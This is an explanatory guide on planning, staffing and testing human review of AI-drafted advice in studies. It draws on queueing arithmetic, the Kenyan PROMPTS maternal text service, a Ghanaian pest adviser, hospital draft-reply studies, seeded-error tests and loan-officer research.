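> Reviewers needed = hours of review per day ÷ (working hours per reviewer × highest acceptable utilisation) = 30 ÷ (6 × 0.8) = 6.25

The team needs seven reviewers, who will be busy about 71% of the time. If looking things up adds a minute to each review, for a total of four minutes, the team needs nine.

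Teams should measure review time in a pilot and plan with the mean, not the median. If nine drafts in ten take one minute each and the tenth takes 21 because the reviewer has to phone the participant, the median is one minute but the mean is three. A team that planned with the median would hire about a third of the staff it needs.

Having seven reviewers at work each day also means employing more than seven. If each reviewer is away one working day in ten, a staff of seven will be complete on only 48% of days. A staff of eight will provide at least seven reviewers on 81% of days, and a staff of nine on 95%. These figures assume that absences are unrelated, but in practice illness spreads between reviewers and their holidays overlap, so training a few people who can step in is worthwhile.

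### Why busy reviewers keep participants waiting

Spare time looks wasteful to whoever pays the wages. But messages arrive irregularly, and a reviewer who is idle at ten o'clock can't save that time for the five drafts that arrive together at eleven. For one reviewer with their own queue, the average wait before a review starts is:

> wait = service time × u/(1 − u)

Service time is the average length of a review, and u is utilisation. The fraction u/(1 − u) is the average number of drafts ahead of a new one, including the one the reviewer is reading. At 80% utilisation there are four, so if reviews average three minutes, the new draft waits 12 minutes on average. At 95% there are 19, and the average wait is 57 minutes. The reviewer does less than a fifth more work, but participants wait almost five times as long. At 95% utilisation, about one draft in 20 waits over three hours.

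Reviewers who share a queue do much better:

| Utilisation | Average wait with one reviewer | Average wait with seven reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 1 minute |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 57 minutes | 7 minutes |

With a shared queue, no draft waits behind one slow case while another reviewer is idle. But reviewers can't always share a queue. The Ghanaian pest adviser sends each farmer's report to an officer who works in that area, so each officer has a separate queue and the single-reviewer figures apply. As a compromise, a neighbouring officer could take any draft that has waited too long.

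These formulas assume that drafts arrive at random but at a steady average rate, that reviewers take them in order, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. They give long-run averages, which exist only when utilisation is below 100%, because otherwise the queue keeps growing. Waits also depend on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly three minutes, the single reviewer's 12-minute wait at 80% utilisation would fall to six minutes. With the mixture of one-minute and 21-minute reviews, it would rise to 30.

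The formulas also assume that the reviewer is free to start at once, which was not true at the Indian hospital that used CataractBot. Sachdeva and colleagues report that seven experts checked the answers to 1,992 messages over 24 weeks, or about 12 a day. Patients waited more than two and a half hours on average for a verdict, presumably because the experts were busy with their normal jobs. Had the experts been free, there would have been almost no wait, since at three minutes each the checks would take roughly 1% of their working time. The experts also often ignored questions that concerned only one patient, because answering them added nothing to the shared reference material and so wouldn't save work later. Staff who review alongside another job need fixed hours for it.

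Messages also don't arrive at a steady rate. Suppose farmers send 360 of the day's 600 questions between seven and nine in the morning, before they go out to spray. Seven reviewers can check 280 drafts in those two hours. At nine o'clock 80 are still waiting, the newest will wait another 34 minutes, and the team catches up by ten. With only five reviewers, 160 drafts are waiting at nine, and the newest will wait over an hour and a half. The team doesn't catch up until one o'clock, when its six hours are over, and many of those farmers will have sprayed by then.

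### PROMPTS, a text-message service that outgrew full review

PROMPTS is a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya. The non-profit Jacaranda Health set it up to send reminders, and the mothers started writing back. According to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), nurses at first answered their questions one by one. The service was getting fewer than 100 questions a day when its director of technology joined, and it now gets 15,000 a day.

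Gavi's *PROMPTS* (March 2024) stated that staff reviewed every reply the AI suggested before it was sent to mothers, and that the service received over 5,000 questions a day. Hamilton's later *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa* reports that the service was by then receiving 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day. AI answered about 70% of them alone, and about a dozen trained nurses handled the rest, which were urgent or complicated.

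If all twelve nurses worked the same eight-hour day without a break, they would have 96 hours between them, or about 30 seconds for each of the 11,000 questions. If they reviewed only the 3,300 questions that the AI passed on, they would have a little over 100 seconds for each. With a dozen nurses on each of three shifts, the time per question would triple, which still isn't much. At three minutes per question and 80% utilisation, reviewing everything would take 115 people, and reviewing only the questions passed on would take 35. These figures support the description in IDRC's *Scaling up health-care access for pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence* of the volume as "far more than can be handled by human staff alone".

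It isn't clear when full review ended, or how complete it ever was. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* that the helpdesk sent automated guidance in roughly 86% of cases during a randomised trial in 2021 and 2022. Staff may have approved those replies with a click, or full review may have been introduced after the trial. Jacaranda's principles, as listed in AI4D's *Revolutionizing Maternal Healthcare with AI* (2025), include keeping humans in the loop, which could mean that nurses read every reply or only 30% of them.

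There seems to be no published error rate for the replies that nobody reviews. The published figures measure how well the software sorts questions. Hamilton quotes an accuracy of 90–93% for identifying a question's type and urgency. Jacaranda Health's *Triaging High Volume Code Mixed Maternal Healthcare Queries in Low Resource Settings* (2023) describes an earlier version, whose main model sorted questions into 58 topics and on average found 84% of the questions belonging to each. The model for general questions about babies found 78%.

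If the software mislabels 7–10% of the 11,000 questions it receives each day, it makes 770 to 1,100 mistakes a day. Many will be harmless, such as filing leg pain under back pain. The dangerous mistake is filing an urgent question as routine, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of how often that happens. If 2% of questions were urgent, software that called every question routine would be right about urgency 98% of the time. Gavi reports that 90% of the high-risk mothers whom PROMPTS flags get hospital care, but that figure leaves out any the software missed.

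In one case that IDRC presents as a success, a woman in her last trimester had headaches, swollen legs and abdominal cramps. PROMPTS advised her to drink more water, raise her legs, and visit a health centre if she started bleeding. Headaches and swelling late in pregnancy can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, so a midwife reviewing the reply would probably have told her to get her blood pressure checked. IDRC may have left out part of the exchange, and someone did phone the woman to ask how she was. Still, this case is a good reason to have a clinician read at least a sample of the automated replies.

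None of this shows that automating the replies was a mistake, since many of these women would otherwise have had no answer, or one that came too late. The trial followed 6,139 women at 40 health facilities and found small improvements in their knowledge, their preparation for birth and their use of routine care. It found no significant effect on whether they sought care for danger signs, which is where a wrong or missing reply would matter most. Vatsa and colleagues tested the scheduled messages, reminders and helpdesk as a package, so we can't tell how much effect the AI's answers had on their own.

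Jacaranda does monitor the service, which had reached 4.4 million mothers by November 2026. *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026) describes a "Health Score" built from indicators such as the share of texts delivered and the share of incoming questions resolved. These indicators help spot a breakdown, but a question that got a confident wrong answer would presumably count as resolved.

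### Routing thresholds and the confident wrong answer

PROMPTS routes each message to whoever should answer it, based on the question. A system can also score the AI's draft and send it to a reviewer if its estimated risk or uncertainty is above a set level, called the routing threshold. Raising the threshold saves staff time because fewer drafts reach a reviewer.

Suppose, as before, that 30 of the 600 daily recommendations are wrong, and that reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see and spoil 1% of the correct drafts. The team sends them only the 180 drafts about which the AI seems least certain. What happens next depends on how well the uncertainty score picks out errors:

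| Arrangement | Wrong drafts that reviewers see | Reviewers needed | Errors that reach participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 of 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 180 drafts, useless score | 9 of 30 | 2 | 26.3 |
| 180 drafts, good score | 20 of 30 | 2 | 19.6 |
| Everything reviewed | 30 of 30 | 7 | 17.7 |

With a good routing score, two reviewers do almost as well as seven, partly because they review fewer correct drafts and so introduce fewer errors into them. This is a strong argument for routing. But if the score is useless, two reviewers give the study very little protection.

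Even with the good score, ten wrong drafts go out without review because the AI had high confidence in them, so better reviewers wouldn't help. The chatbot for Indian health workers also had high confidence in its inaccurate answers.

Recommendations that could do severe harm should therefore go to a reviewer whatever their score. The team also needs to read a random sample of the drafts below the threshold, because the errors that the score missed are in the drafts nobody reviewed. Suppose the team checks 42 of the 420 unreviewed drafts each day, which takes about two hours, and catches every error in them. Over 20 days, it will find about 20 errors with the good score and about 42 with the useless one.

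### Pezego-HITL and the cost of approving a draft

Pezego-HITL, the pest adviser that Li and colleagues tested in Ghana, uses a threshold to decide when it can reuse advice that an officer has already approved. The new case must match the old one in crop, pest and growth stage. The software then calculates a score between 0 and 1:

> score = 0.6 × match in location + 0.4 × similarity of the damage descriptions

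The system reuses stored advice if the score is at least 0.83. When the locations match perfectly, the damage descriptions need a similarity of only about 0.58, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.83. Two farmers in the same district might therefore get the same advice even if one has a few chewed leaves and the other is losing the field. Li and colleagues say that stored advice goes out immediately, but also that officers validate all drafts, so it isn't clear whether an officer checks stored advice again before it is reused.

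The system had 95% of answers ready within 12.9 seconds, compared with 28.6 seconds for a version that wrote and checked every answer afresh. That helps where the phone network is poor. But 70% of the officers said a recommendation normally took them between two and 24 hours, so saving 16 seconds won't make much difference if the draft then waits for an officer.

The officers' workload could become a serious problem in a bad week. Each officer supports 1,481 farmers on average. If every farmer sent one report in a season of 100 working days, an officer would get about 15 a day and spend 45 minutes reviewing them, at three minutes each. If an armyworm outbreak led a third of those farmers to send reports in the same five days, the officer would get about 99 a day and need five hours a day to review them, in the same week that farmers most want visits.

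#### A formula that leaves out reading

Li and colleagues propose a formula for the cost of supervision. In words:

> cost = λ₁ × share of drafts that officers change + λ₂ × average extent of the changes

The weight λ₁ is the penalty for starting an edit, and λ₂ is the penalty for making it more extensive. An accepted draft adds no penalty, whether the officer spent ten minutes comparing the dose with the label or approved it without reading it.

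Officers may spend most of their time reading. Suppose they spent two minutes reading each of the study's 135 reports and another five minutes editing each of the 33 they changed (14 of them only in wording). They would have spent 270 minutes reading and 165 editing, and the formula would leave out the 270. Li and colleagues also want the system to minimise the formula's result, which is a poor target because the surest way to minimise it is to have officers who approve everything. A better measure is the total time officers spend, including time on drafts they don't change.

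#### Acceptance is not proof

Li and colleagues count all 116 accepted reports, out of 135, as correct, so they put the AI's accuracy at 86%. If the officers missed some errors, and all 19 of their substantive changes corrected real ones, the true figure is lower:

| Share of errors that officers caught | Wrong reports in total | Wrong reports among the 116 accepted | Share of reports that were correct |
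|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 0 | 86% |
| 60% | 32 | 13 | 77% |
| One-third | 57 | 38 | 58% |

The true figure could also be higher than 86%, because an officer who adds a local brand name to sound advice isn't correcting an error. To find out, someone would have to grade the accepted reports without knowing what the officers had decided.

The problem also affects the study's larger test. Li and colleagues used an AI judge to score the 1,240 simulated cases, and they validated the judge by comparing it with the officers' decisions. A judge that overlooked the same mistakes as the officers would have looked accurate. (The reported agreement is slightly odd as well. The judge found 16 of the 19 changed reports and raised two false alarms, which gives a kappa of about 0.84, but the paper reports 0.77.)

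In a survey, 14 of the 30 officers agreed that they had noticed the AI making mistakes. The survey didn't measure how often they noticed mistakes, so it doesn't support Li and colleagues' description of mistakes "in nearly half of the cases".

### What AI drafts cost hospital staff

Hospitals have better records of reviewers' time because their software logs what staff do. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes ten months of logs from a New York health system, covering more than 55,000 patient messages. Staff who started from an AI draft took a median of 331 seconds to respond, compared with 355 for those who wrote from scratch.

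That is a saving of 24 seconds, but staff used only about one draft in five, so the average saving is less than five seconds per draft shown. Spending six seconds glancing at each unused draft would cancel it out. The 24 seconds may also be an overestimate, since staff chose which drafts to use and probably chose the easy ones. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports that the AI also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never got a reply. A study can easily avoid that waste by not drafting advice for messages that need no reply, such as "thank you".

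Other hospitals have had similar results. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* followed 122 physicians in San Diego. With AI drafts, they spent longer reading messages, took just as long to reply and sent longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reviewed 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. A team should therefore time its reviewers instead of asking them whether the tool saves time.

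*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a clinician would have to add to and delete from an AI draft to turn it into the reply they had written to the same message. The Dartmouth researchers used 144,000 of their 146,000 conversations to train models and ran their tests on much smaller sets. The best models reduced the editing by an estimated 25–26% compared with writing a reply from scratch.

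The best AI drafts were about as useful as a colleague's. When Seegmiller and colleagues gave clinicians another clinician's reply as a draft, it reduced the editing by 24%. Much of the remaining editing came from clinicians wanting to say different things, so a written standard might save reviewers more time than a better model would.

The estimate treats deleting a sentence as equal to writing one, although deleting is much quicker. It also assumes that clinicians would rewrite a draft until it matched their own reply, but many would send a decent draft as it was. The comparison between clinicians used only 40 messages, and nobody measured editing time. The commercial models in the test, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also older than the current ones.

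The type of editing matters for staffing. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but small AI models with minimal instructions did so in only 2%. Those models gave a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux who wrote that she still felt sick. The AI's draft suggested changes to her diet, while her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer has to discard such a draft, ask the question and return to the case when the participant answers, so the team should count it as two reviews.

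Review in a study is there to protect participants, so researchers should budget for it as extra work and not count on AI drafts to save the time it takes. One of the university advisers who tried AdvisorX told Jiang and colleagues that if every response needed verifying, "it didn't help me at all", which is a fair complaint about a tool meant to save work.

### What to do when there is too much to review

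Most growing studies will eventually produce more advice than their reviewers can check. The team should decide in advance what to do then, because otherwise the reviewers will just read faster. If five reviewers with 30 hours between them get 900 drafts instead of 600, they can keep up by spending two minutes on each instead of three, without anyone having decided that they should. The queue stays short and participants get their answers on time, so the only sign of trouble is in the log, where review times fall as volume rises.

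Participants can't see this happening either. In the Ghanaian survey, 34 of 36 farmers agreed that they trusted the advice more when they knew an officer had checked it. If the officer spent only five seconds on it, those farmers might have been safer if they had been told that nobody had checked it.

There are four honest ways to respond to overload:

- **Delay.** Reviewers take the drafts with the nearest deadlines and the greatest potential harm first, and the system tells everyone else how long they will wait. This works for a busy morning but not for a lasting shortage, because the backlog will keep growing.
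- **Send only pre-approved text.** An expert writes this text before the study opens. For example: "We cannot check advice on doses today. Please do not spray until you have spoken to your extension officer on this number."
- **Pause enrolment.** This doesn't reduce the current workload, so the team has to do it early. If each participant asks a question every four days, 2,400 participants produce 600 questions a day. Enrolling another 100 people a week adds 25 questions a day. Seven reviewers would pass 80% utilisation after three weeks and 100% after ten.
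- **Switch the AI off.** Participants still need somewhere to turn, so the team should keep a telephone line open and follow up any advice that might already be causing harm.

The written rules for the study with seven reviewers could look like this. The numbers are a starting point and should be adjusted based on a pilot.

| Trigger | What the team does | What participants get |
|---|---|---|
| The day's expected work exceeds 80% of reviewers' time | Calls in trained reserves and leaves low-risk drafts until last | An estimate of the delay |
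| A draft has used half of its time limit | Moves it to the front of the queue | The checked advice, usually on time |
| A draft will miss its time limit | Sends pre-approved text, and phones if a mistake or a delay could do severe harm | Safe general advice and a telephone number |
| Utilisation stays above 80% for a week | Pauses enrolment | The normal service |
| Utilisation exceeds 100% for two days, or fewer than five reviewers are at work | Switches off the AI | A notice of the closure and where to get help |

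Before switching the AI back on, the team should check that it has enough reviewers to clear the backlog as well as handle new work. If 200 old drafts are waiting and 600 new ones arrive each day, seven reviewers working at full capacity would catch up in a day, six would take just under two days, and five would never catch up.

A team shouldn't handle a busy afternoon by shortening the review, skipping the second reader or raising the routing threshold. There may be good reasons to make review lighter, but doing so changes the protection promised in the protocol, so it needs the ethics board's approval and evidence that reviewers still catch the errors that matter.

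## Testing whether review makes the advice better

Reviewers can review every draft on time without making participants any safer. To find out whether review works, a team has to compare reviewers' decisions with the right answers. The share of drafts that reviewers approve is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't show whether their decisions were right.

### What an approval rate hides

In an invented study, two reviewers each get 600 drafts, of which 30 are wrong. Both approve 95% of them.

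| | Wrong drafts corrected | Correct drafts made wrong | Approval rate | Errors that reach participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 27 of 30 | 3 of 570 | 95% | 6 |
| Careless reviewer | 3 of 30 | 27 of 570 | 95% | 54 |

The override rate, the share of drafts that reviewers change, depends on the AI's error rate (e), the detection rate (d) and the false correction rate (f).

> Override rate = e·d + (1−e)·f

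The log gives the team only the total, and many combinations of the other three fit it. Harmless rewording raises the override rate further.

The approval rate is still useful as a warning sign. If it rises from 90% to 98% in two weeks and nobody has changed the model, reviewers may well have started skimming the recommendations.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that the team places among the drafts to see whether reviewers catch it. The best source is the AI's own mistakes from the pilot, because reviewers may learn to recognise errors that a colleague invented. Seeded errors should include omissions as well as false statements. Before using one, the team should check that a careful expert can find it from the information on the review screen.

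With 600 drafts a day, six seeds a day would add 1% to the workload, or 18 minutes at three minutes each. After ten working days, reviewers will have seen 60 seeds. If they miss 18, the miss rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 20% to 43% (using Wilson's method, which suits small samples).

If reviewers miss none of the 60, their true miss rate could still be about 5% (three divided by 60, the same rule of thumb as for the Boston chats).

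Sixty seeds can be enough to show that review is failing badly, but they are too few for more precise comparisons. Suppose the miss rate rises from 30% to 45% after the team hires new staff. With 60 seeds before and 60 after, the team would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the change. It would need roughly 160 in each period for an 80% chance.

Ranking individual reviewers is even harder. If seven reviewers share 60 seeds, each gets eight or nine, and a reviewer who misses four of eight could have a true miss rate from 22% to 78%. The team also learns much less from six errors that each appear ten times than from 60 different errors.

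Seeded errors can make reviewers look better than they are. If the AI makes only six real errors a day, adding six seeded ones doubles the total, which gives reviewers more reason to stay alert. This is good for participants while the seeding lasts, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors once it stops. Seeded errors also cover only the kinds of mistake the team already knows about.

The false correction rate needs a different approach because it is usually small. Suppose the team mixes in 300 drafts that it knows are correct, and reviewers introduce errors into three. The estimated rate is 1%, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, review could break even at an AI error rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 4.6%, so the test wouldn't settle whether review helps.

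Having an expert grade every real draft that reviewers changed takes less work, since reviewers can't spoil a draft without changing it. In the earlier example of an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers change about 24 of 600 drafts a day. Grading ten days of changes means reading about 240 drafts, but it covers all 5,700 drafts the AI got right in that time. If reviewers spoiled 57 of those, the interval for the share spoiled would be only about 0.8% to 1.3%.

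### Keeping seeded errors away from participants

Airports have tested baggage screeners in this way for more than 20 years. Software called threat image projection occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener spots the threat and presses a button, a message explains that the picture was artificial. Another message appears if the screener misses it. The screener also has to look at the bag again without the added picture, because the bag could contain a real weapon.

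A study should never put a seeded error into advice that a real participant is waiting for. Unlike a picture of a bomb, which can't hurt a passenger, a wrong pesticide dose can hurt a farmer if the message goes out. The study should use an invented case, or an old one with the personal details changed, and attach it to a dummy account.

Several other safeguards are worth having:

- The sending software refuses to deliver any draft with a seed's hidden label, even if the dummy account fails.
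- The dummy account's telephone number rings at the study office, since a conscientious reviewer may try to call the participant.
- As soon as the reviewer decides, the screen reveals the seed and explains the error.
- Seeds never enter the reference material or a store of approved advice. In a system like the Ghanaian pest adviser, which reuses approved recommendations, one missed seed could reach many farmers.
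- Someone who doesn't review drafts keeps the list of seeds and checks every day that the software has stopped each one.
- The team stops seeding when the queue is long, so that no participant waits behind a test.

The team should try to break these safeguards before the study opens, for example by approving 20 harmless seeds and checking that none leaves the system.

Reviewers should be told that the study includes seeded drafts, but not which ones they are. If managers use the results to punish reviewers, they may protect themselves by changing or escalating anything slightly doubtful, which raises both the detection rate and the false correction rate.

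### Blind second review of a random sample

An expert has to read real drafts to find the kinds of error that nobody thought to seed. The team picks the drafts at random and shows the expert the AI's original version, without the first reviewer's decision. The sample should include some drafts that the first reviewer changed, or the expert will know that the first reviewer approved them all.

Suppose reviewers have corrected 180 wrong drafts out of 6,000 and approved about 5,760. An expert reads 300 of the approved drafts and finds six errors, or 2%. That suggests reviewers missed about 115 errors among all the approved drafts, which makes the detection rate 180 ÷ (180 + 115), or 61%. The interval for the 2% runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, so the true detection rate could be from about 42% to 77%.

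The expert will miss some errors too, so the true detection rate is probably lower. If two people read the same drafts independently, the overlap between the errors they find gives a rough idea of how many both missed. If one finds 18 errors and the other finds 15, with ten in common, the first reader found two-thirds of the second's errors. The first reader's 18 are therefore probably about two-thirds of a total of 27. Together the two found 23, leaving about four that neither noticed. This method underestimates the total if both readers tend to miss the same errors, as they often will.

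By the time an expert finds a dangerous mistake, the participant will often already have the advice. Someone should therefore read the sample within a day or two, and the expert needs a quick way to alert the person who contacts participants.

### Scoring drafts before and after editing

A third test shows whether reviewers' changes improve the advice. Graders see the AI's draft and the reviewer's version side by side, in random order and without labels, and decide which would serve the participant better. They should also rate how much harm each version could do.

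Only pairs in which graders prefer one version count towards the result. If they prefer the reviewer's version in 30 of 60 pairs and the AI's in 12, and see no difference in 18, the comparison is 30 against 12. A split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time if the changes made no difference on average. In Google's test of g-AMIE, this kind of scoring showed that physicians' edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved.

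The team needs to have kept the versions from before and after review. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, did this when it introduced AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of 100 random visits. For each visit, Penda had the notes from before the AI's feedback, the feedback and the final notes. Penda's own quality team rated 85 of the AI's responses as good or outstanding and 14 as neutral, and couldn't judge the other one. It found none unsafe, although 99 safe responses are compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 3%. The records also showed that clinicians had often ignored correct advice, which the ratings alone would not have revealed.

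### Whether people and AI together beat either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

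People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Adding AI improved on people's performance when they were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of those experiments show the pattern:

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
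|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are worse at it than the AI can't. If so, reviewers can help a study most when they are better than the AI at the task.

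Those experiments mostly predate current language models, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and combine their results. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some of the data may be wrong. Results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the better results.

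*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* offers a more hopeful interpretation of the 2024 results. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When people saw the AI's explanations and got this feedback, people and AI together tended to outperform either alone (g = 0.30, though the interval includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). No experiment varied the feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. The results are still a good reason to tell reviewers immediately whether they caught a seeded error, since their normal work rarely shows them whether they were right.

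The form of the advice may also matter. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed answers from 667 people who could discuss multiple-choice questions with a language model. People improved even on questions that the model couldn't answer alone. In a second set of data, 1,621 people saw the AI's advice and explanation but couldn't reply. On every question where the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who didn't. A reviewer who can only approve or edit a draft is more like the people who couldn't reply. Letting reviewers question the AI might help, but the two sets of data involved different people and tasks.

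A smaller experiment directly tested what happens when people may adjust an algorithm's estimates. Sele and Chugunova, who summarise it in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs, asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university, to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could use estimates from a statistical model or from other people. The two sets of estimates were almost identical, so any difference in how students treated them came from the label.

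Students were keener to use the algorithm when they could adjust its estimates, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, though for the algorithm's estimates alone the loss was not statistically significant. They were also less likely to adjust an estimate that was far off than one that was nearly right, and when they did, they tended to change it by less. A study needs reviewers to do the opposite. The students had only short profiles and no relevant expertise, so the result is a warning about reviewers who have no knowledge to add to the AI's estimates.

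### Loan officers who adjust automated decisions

Finance has some of the best evidence from real work, although it concerns lenders' decisions, not advice to borrowers. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment in which loan evaluators and an algorithm assessed applications together. The combination did better than either alone.

Lu, one of the researchers, explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was usually right and that the gains came from a small number of cases. Evaluators improved decisions when they overrode the algorithm because its reasons contradicted each other, but frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made their disagreements more accurate but hardly changed how often they disagreed, so measuring only the override rate would not have revealed the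 improvement.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit. Half of them, chosen at random, got a slider with which they could adjust the credit limit that a model recommended for each customer. Their customers' credit risk then improved compared with the other half's, but only among private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For customers about whom the model had more information, human judgement added nothing measurable. Where lenders were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse risks, though they also won more sales. (Costello sits on the advisory board of the company that runs the platform.)

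Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed 18,490 small-business loans from a lender in Zhejiang, China, whose officers could change the AI's terms. The officers lent more than the AI recommended, for longer and at lower interest. The lender earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 under the AI's terms. Officers added more value when they had noted facts such as a son's willingness to help with the interest. They added less, or lost money, when they came from the borrower's home town, and they did worse at the busiest hours and around holidays.

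The figure for the AI is the weak point, because nobody knows what would have happened under its loan terms. Chen and colleagues assume that a borrower would have been equally likely to default on a smaller, shorter and more expensive loan. In slides from ABFER (2026), the conference where they presented the work, a discussant called this the most troubling assumption. Profit also measures the lender's interest, whereas a study team would need to know whether borrowers were better off.

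Halfway through 2024, the company began to judge the officers on defaults as well as the number of loans they approved. The losses linked to home-town ties shrank from about 1.6% of the loan amount to 0.3%, which could easily be chance. But a large screen in the meeting room displayed approvals live, and officers who lagged behind their colleagues did even worse than before. A study should judge reviewers on quality and shouldn't publish a ranking of who clears the most drafts.

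Reviewers may also see risks that a model misses. *Second Opinions*, a study of the American lender LendingClub, reports that human checks led to higher interest rates for borrowers with identical credit profiles. The reviewers' changes helped predict defaults, even after accounting for the AI's prediction.

The study closest to advice comes from a German savings bank. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, asked 27 bankers to recommend whether customers should invest in particular personal loans. The bankers saw an AI's risk rating for each loan and had the final say. Their recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases, but were no more accurate. (They were three percentage points less accurate, which could be chance.)

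Customers nevertheless followed advice from a banker working with AI more closely than advice from the AI alone, especially on risky loans. Another experiment suggested that people felt more emotional trust when a banker was involved but did not think the advice was better. In this case, following the advice more closely left customers better off. But if a study's reviewers miss a dangerous error, the same trust could make participants more likely to act on the faulty advice.

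### The AI Consult trial in Kenya

After its early audit, Penda Health rebuilt AI Consult to run in the background of every visit. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a full medical degree. As an officer types, GPT-4o reads the notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a serious concern, which the officer must read but need not act on. In a study of 39,849 visits by Korom and colleagues, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

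In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients did better. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients. Neither the patients nor the staff who telephoned them 3 and 14 days later knew which officers had the AI.

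The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

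The difference in treatment failure was not statistically significant. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the AI, and the two results presumably differ because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw officers with the AI and 401 saw officers without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

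The adjusted result was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement.

The officers' notes did improve. Six family doctors rated whether the diagnosis and treatment plan were appropriate in 2,000 visits. For both, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher when the officer had used AI Consult. Antibiotics cost 15 US cents less per patient, while running the AI cost about four cents. None of the 33 serious events during the trial appeared to result from the AI, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm.

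Clinical officers made the decisions in both groups of the trial, and in one group an AI checked their work. The trial therefore doesn't measure the value of human review. Measuring that would require a group that receives the AI's advice without human review, as in the invented loan trial.

The Kenyan trial shows how little an override rate can reveal. The family doctors assessed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The doctors thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28% of cases, so many of the unjustified choices must have involved following only part of the advice.

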